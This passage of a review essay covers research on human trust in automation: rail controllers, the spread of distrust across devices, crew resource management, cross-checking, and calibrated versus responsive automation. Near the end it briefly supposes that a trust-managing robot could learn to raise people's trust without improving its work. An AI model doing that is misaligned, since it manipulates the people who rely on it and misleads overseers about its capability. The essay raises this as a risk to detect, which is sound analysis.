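| Role | Delays, current system | Delays, automated trains | Disruption, current system | Disruption, automated trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase for the two groups of controllers was statistically significant with delays but not with disruption. The automated sessions always came second and repeated the same scenarios, which participants said made them easier, so practice should have hidden some of the increase. But the software had faults and could not yet detect or resolve timetable conflicts, so a finished version might create less work.

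Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 over the day (p = 0.045). The study had no comparison group, and technical problems prevented the researchers from measuring performance, so it is unclear whether the lower trust was more accurate. The controllers still had a good reason to reject this version, since it gave them extra work without settling who should do it. More information about how reliably the trains drove would not have solved that problem.

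### How distrust spreads

Someone who loses trust in one device may also lose trust in others that work perfectly. Researchers call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, where a person judges each device separately. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) summarises experiments in which people watched several gauges, each with an automated aid that reported failures.

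In the first experiment, by Keller and Rice, people monitored two gauges, each with an automated aid, while flying a simulated uncrewed aircraft. They trusted a perfect aid less when the other aid was unreliable. Later experiments tested whether one unreliable aid would matter less among more good ones. The effect persisted with four gauges, and with eight when a single aid was only 70 per cent reliable. False alarms from one aid reduced trust in the others more than missed failures did.

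A person who followed every aid at a rate equal to the group's average reliability would reject some good advice from the perfect aids. With one 70 per cent reliable aid and one perfect aid, the average is 85 per cent, so the person would reject 15 per cent of the perfect aid's advice. With one 70 per cent reliable aid and seven perfect ones, the average is 96.25 per cent, so the person would reject 3.75 per cent of each perfect aid's advice. Adding good aids should therefore reduce the share of each perfect aid's advice that is rejected, even if people never learn to tell the aids apart.

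Telling people which aids are reliable doesn't seem to be enough to make them treat each aid separately. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, gave people information and feedback about four aids that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Overall performance improved, but judging by how often they agreed with each aid, people still largely treated the four as one system.

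Rice and colleagues then ran two online surveys. In the first, 94 people imagined a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone rated their trust in the mask system, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screen. In the second, 120 people imagined driving a hired car, which for some had a faulty low-fuel light. The failure accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in people's average trust in the first survey and 33 per cent in the second.

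These percentages exaggerate the spread because each average includes the device that failed. If trust in the masks fell by 4 points and trust in the other four devices did not change, the average would still fall by 0.8. Rice and colleagues report that trust in the other devices fell too, but their main tests do not isolate that fall. People who said they felt negative when automation fails lost more trust in the working devices. This feeling explained 21 and 18 per cent of the variation in the two surveys, but it is not a very informative predictor, because people answered the question about it just after rating their trust and the question covers nearly the same thing.

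In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice used the oxygen mask story with 392 participants in the United States and India and found that distrust also spread to people. Those who read about the failure gave lower trust ratings to the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. The participants' emotions statistically accounted for at least part of the effect.

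Some of this spread is reasonable. Suppose one airline in ten neglects maintenance, and masks drop by mistake on one flight in 1,000 at those airlines but on one in 10,000 at the others. A passenger who sees the masks drop should raise their estimate that the airline neglects maintenance from 10 to about 53 per cent. It would then make sense to trust the landing gear and the maintenance manager less. It is harder to justify trusting the flight attendants less, or a gauge aid that has proved perfect on its own.

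Operators in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant lost trust mainly in the controller that had failed. The controllers may have been easier to tell apart because each acted on something different, whereas the gauge aids all did the same job. Designers might therefore limit the spread of distrust by making components look and behave differently. Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, propose human-like features for this purpose. But if the components share a sensor or power supply, separating them on the screen would encourage unwarranted trust.

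Distrust can also reinforce itself within a team. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, describes simulated drone crews in which low trust in an autonomous member set off negative feedback loops and hindered collaboration. Reputation matters too, because some people encounter automation only through others. For example, an officer on a conventional ship has to predict what a nearby autonomous ship will do without ever having used its controls.

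### Crew resource management

Crew resource management trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. It covers communication, dividing up work, leadership and questioning a superior. It developed after accidents such as the 1978 crash of United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the crew dealt with a landing gear problem. Investigators found that the captain had not responded properly to the low fuel, and that the other crew members had either not understood how serious it was or not made their concern clear to him.

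In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of crew resource management training. The training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but there was too little evidence to tell whether it prevented accidents. Accidents are so rare that an airline would need many years of flights to measure a change. Some of the best evidence on outcomes comes from surgery. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that annual surgical mortality fell by 18 per cent at 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their teams in similar methods, and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet trained theirs. The researchers did not assign the hospitals at random, and they were not studying automation.

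### Stating intentions aloud

A pilot who says "descending to 5,000 feet" before entering the altitude gives the other pilot a chance to object. In 1981, Clayton Foushee and Karen Manos found that Boeing 747 simulator crews who exchanged more information about the state of the flight tended to make fewer errors. Good crews may just talk more, so this does not show that making a crew talk more would improve its flying.

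Many airlines also require pilots to read out changes in the autopilot's mode. But a pilot who doesn't expect a mode change may not notice it, as happened at Bangalore. Reading the display after every input would catch more mistakes but take more time.

When one member of a team is a machine, the designer has to decide what it announces and when. Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, point out that people in human teams develop shared expectations of one another's roles, which might not have been possible with the machines of the time. Operators therefore had to learn where a machine displayed its information and which mode they had to be in to get it. Better speech technology has made part of this easier, but it doesn't enable a machine to work out which information a busy colleague is missing.

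In a 2018 experiment by Nathan McNeese and colleagues, three-person teams flew a simulated drone with either a human or a computer as pilot. Teams with the computer pilot did as well overall as ordinary human teams but photographed targets less efficiently. In a third set of teams, the pilot was a trained experimenter who coordinated the flow of information, and these teams did better than both of the others on most measures. Well-timed communication may therefore matter more than whether a teammate is human.

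### Cross-checking

Cross-checking means that one person verifies another's work from the original information. Its value depends on how independent the two people's mistakes are. If each misses a share m of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both will miss

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Two people who each miss 30 per cent of errors will together miss 9 per cent if their misses are unrelated. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will miss 19.5 per cent. If they always miss the same errors, they will miss 30 per cent, and the second check is useless. The second check can also become useless if each person is less careful because the other is checking. If both come to miss 55 per cent of errors, together they will miss about 30 per cent even if their misses are unrelated.

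When automation gives two people the same display, they are more likely to make related mistakes. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in 2000 with students who did a simulated flight task alone or in pairs. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Training about these errors made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unreported events. A useful cross-check therefore needs a separate source of information. For example, one pilot might read the route from the computer while the other reads it from the original clearance.

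A machine can take the second role, for example by checking the altitude the pilot typed against the one air traffic control sent. It won't get bored, but it will repeat any error in data it shares with the first system, and it may check only what its designers thought of. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) lists mutual monitoring and backup among the components of good human teamwork. Both require noticing that a colleague is struggling, which a person can often tell from the colleague's voice or a long silence.

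In 2010, the crew of Qantas Flight 32 had to compensate for an automated system that could not detect when its checklist had stopped helping. An engine on the Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes, the crew responded to many alerts. The checklist display often directed them to repeat the same actions, even as leaking fuel unbalanced the aircraft. They eventually set the checklist aside, worked out what still functioned and landed safely. A human colleague reading out the checklist could have noticed that it was no longer helping.

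### Training together

People who train together learn what to expect from their colleagues as well as from the automation. In 1986, Foushee and colleagues compared 20 airline crews in a simulator. Half had just flown together for several days, while the others were rested but had not recently flown as a crew. The crews that had just flown together made fewer serious errors although they were tired, apparently because their members were used to working with each other.

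Human-only teams may gain more from familiarity than teams with an AI member. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), human-only teams benefited more from experience and performed better overall, though not on easy tasks. An AI member that adapted better to its teammates might narrow the gap. It would also need to stay predictable, because a software update could make what its teammates had learned about it out of date.

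In a control centre, shared training would put controllers, supervisors and pilots through the same staged failure. They could then find out, for example, whether each expects someone else to cancel a bad turn. Training each person separately to use the tool would not reveal this. No experiment described here has tested whether joint training improves reliance on automation more than individual training does.

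### What submariners said

In the conference paper *Trust in Automation*, Megan Field and Paul Bass (2019) studied how people in the armed forces think about trust. Field was a doctoral student, and Bass had served in the Royal Navy's submarine service for 33 years. Their research included interviews and focus groups with seven civilians and 20 members of the UK armed forces, nine of them submariners.

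The participants disagreed about whether military life makes people more willing to trust technology. Some thought training had taught them to trust according to command responsibility, while others thought bad experiences and a rigid hierarchy made it harder to adapt. Participants often said that automation takes away independence, particularly when it does work that belonged to a human teammate. Submariners expressed this most clearly. Because they objected to losing independence rather than to unreliability, their reluctance might remain even if the automation worked perfectly.

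The paper also claims that trust is harder to facilitate when operators are overloaded or when a system's perceived capability differs from its actual capability, and that operators' mental picture may degrade as a result. These claims come from its review of earlier research, and the interviews did not test them. The claim about perceived capability is better supported. Field and Bass cite studies in which people distrusted automation and misjudged its accuracy even when it was always right. Overload could plausibly stop an operator from noticing such a mismatch, but the paper includes no workload measurements that would show this.

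Field and Bass recommend displays that accurately show a system's capability and reliability, and training on its limits before people use it. Both are sensible, but neither would address the concerns of a submariner who understands the automation well and still resents losing the work.

### Twelve concerns from the bridge

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik (2026) collected written answers about safe automation from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. They used a statistical model to sort the answers into 12 topics. The Norwegian SciTech News article *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists the topics with quotations.

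| Area | What officers want or worry about |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Reliable automation; backup systems; ability to cope with different sea and traffic conditions; systems that are easy to use, with training for operators |
| Human control | Reliability combined with human control; a way to override the automation; people who remain present |
| Work on board | Enough crew; officers who stay competent and alert; someone to do essential tasks such as maintenance; a plan for emergencies |
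| Introduction | Gradual, controlled introduction with independent safety assessment |

The study recorded what the officers said they needed but did not test whether meeting those needs would make ships safer. Several of the 12 topics overlap, so their number partly reflects how the researchers set up the model. The answers are still useful because they cover matters a trust questionnaire would miss, such as who will evacuate the passengers. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over 4 metres unless it took the bad-weather route that human crews use.

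That officer was worried about a shared custom, not the ship's ability to steer. Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), found something similar in interviews and observations on highly automated car ferries. Officers generally trusted the automation already on board, and they came to trust it when it sailed in line with good seamanship. In a survey of 2,016 officers, those most committed to their profession were especially doubtful about future autonomous ships. They may be protecting their jobs and status, but they may also know more about what could go wrong.

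### Is the organisation ready?

An organisation can introduce reliable automation before its staff and procedures are ready for it. Dressler and colleagues rated the Dutch rail technology at level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, but estimated that human readiness, which covers roles, procedures and training, was at about level 3. They recommend developing the two together instead of leaving training until just before opening day.

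Their guidelines recommend that companies involve users in the design, agree on responsibilities across departments, simplify the system, allow time for training, give middle managers an active role, keep staff informed about other changes and test everything with users. In a small ranking exercise, 22 railway staff gave high priority to a system that works well, involvement in its development and sufficient training.

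The guidelines also draw on a review of 14 articles about new technology in transport. Seven of the articles mentioned complex or uncertain systems as an obstacle, and six mentioned involving the people affected as a help. These counts show how often each point came up, not how much difference it made. The simulation is a better argument for involving users early, because the controllers identified a conflict between their roles before the system reached a real railway.

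### Matched trust or responsive automation?

Most research on trust in automation aims at calibration. In 2021, Erin Chiou and John Lee proposed a relational view, arguing that designers should support a continuing process of trusting by making automation responsive to people and able to resolve conflicting goals. The National Academies drew heavily on their work.

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee later set out five draft criteria for responsiveness. The criteria might apply to a conflict tool as follows.

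| Criterion | What a responsive conflict tool would do |
|---|---|
| Ability | Have the data and time it needs, and warn the controller promptly when it does not |
| Human-centred | Notice when the controller has missed a signal, and respond |
| Collaboration | Make clear which aircraft it is handling and which it has left to the controller |
| Contextualisation | Adjust to storms, to the controller's feedback and to faults in its own equipment |
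| Prioritisation | Put the shared goal first, even when it conflicts with the controller's own |

Chiou and Jessica Lee found support for all five criteria in earlier research but had not yet tested them with participants. The last criterion raises a difficult question about whom the tool responds to. If managers want more aircraft per hour and the controller wants more space between planes, a tool that follows the managers' goal may seem unresponsive to the controller.

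The case for the relational view is strongest where people and automation have different goals or different information. The National Academies note that people may distrust an AI system that performs well because it acts on information they cannot see. Knowing its success rate would not tell them whose goal it was serving. Calibration can also do nothing to improve results when a person and a machine fail on the same cases. If both are right on the same 90 cases out of 100, the person will get 90 right whether or not they follow the machine. Relying on a mediocre machine can also be sensible if it frees people for other work, as it did for the Army aviators.

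Defenders of calibration can still argue that people need to know when a machine is wrong. People could trust a tool more than its performance warrants because it responds to them, apologises and changes its plan. Responding to instructions also takes attention, and regulators may not allow safety-critical software to change its behaviour freely. Researchers can check calibration against a record of the machine's performance, but they are still working out how to measure responsiveness.

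*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes trust satisficing, an approach between the two. It aims for enough trust to meet the mission's needs as they change. The robot would estimate trust from people's behaviour and adjust its own behaviour in response, while leaving room for people to take responsibility for value judgements. However, a robot could learn to raise trust without improving its work. To detect this, designers would need to measure its capability separately, so even a relational system would depend on calibration.

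An experiment could test the two views against each other by comparing two versions of a conflict tool that are right equally often. One would revise its proposals when the controller gave it a new priority, such as keeping aircraft clear of a storm. The other would produce equally good revisions without accepting instructions. Researchers would train one group of controllers on each version until both groups could predict their tool's errors equally well, then change the team's goals halfway through a session.

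If calibration is what matters, both groups should do about equally well after the change. If the relational view is right, controllers who can direct the tool should settle conflicts between goals sooner and keep the traffic safer, even though they know no more about its reliability. The researchers would also need to include some wrong proposals, because the tool's responsiveness would do harm if it led controllers to like the tool more but accept more of its mistakes.
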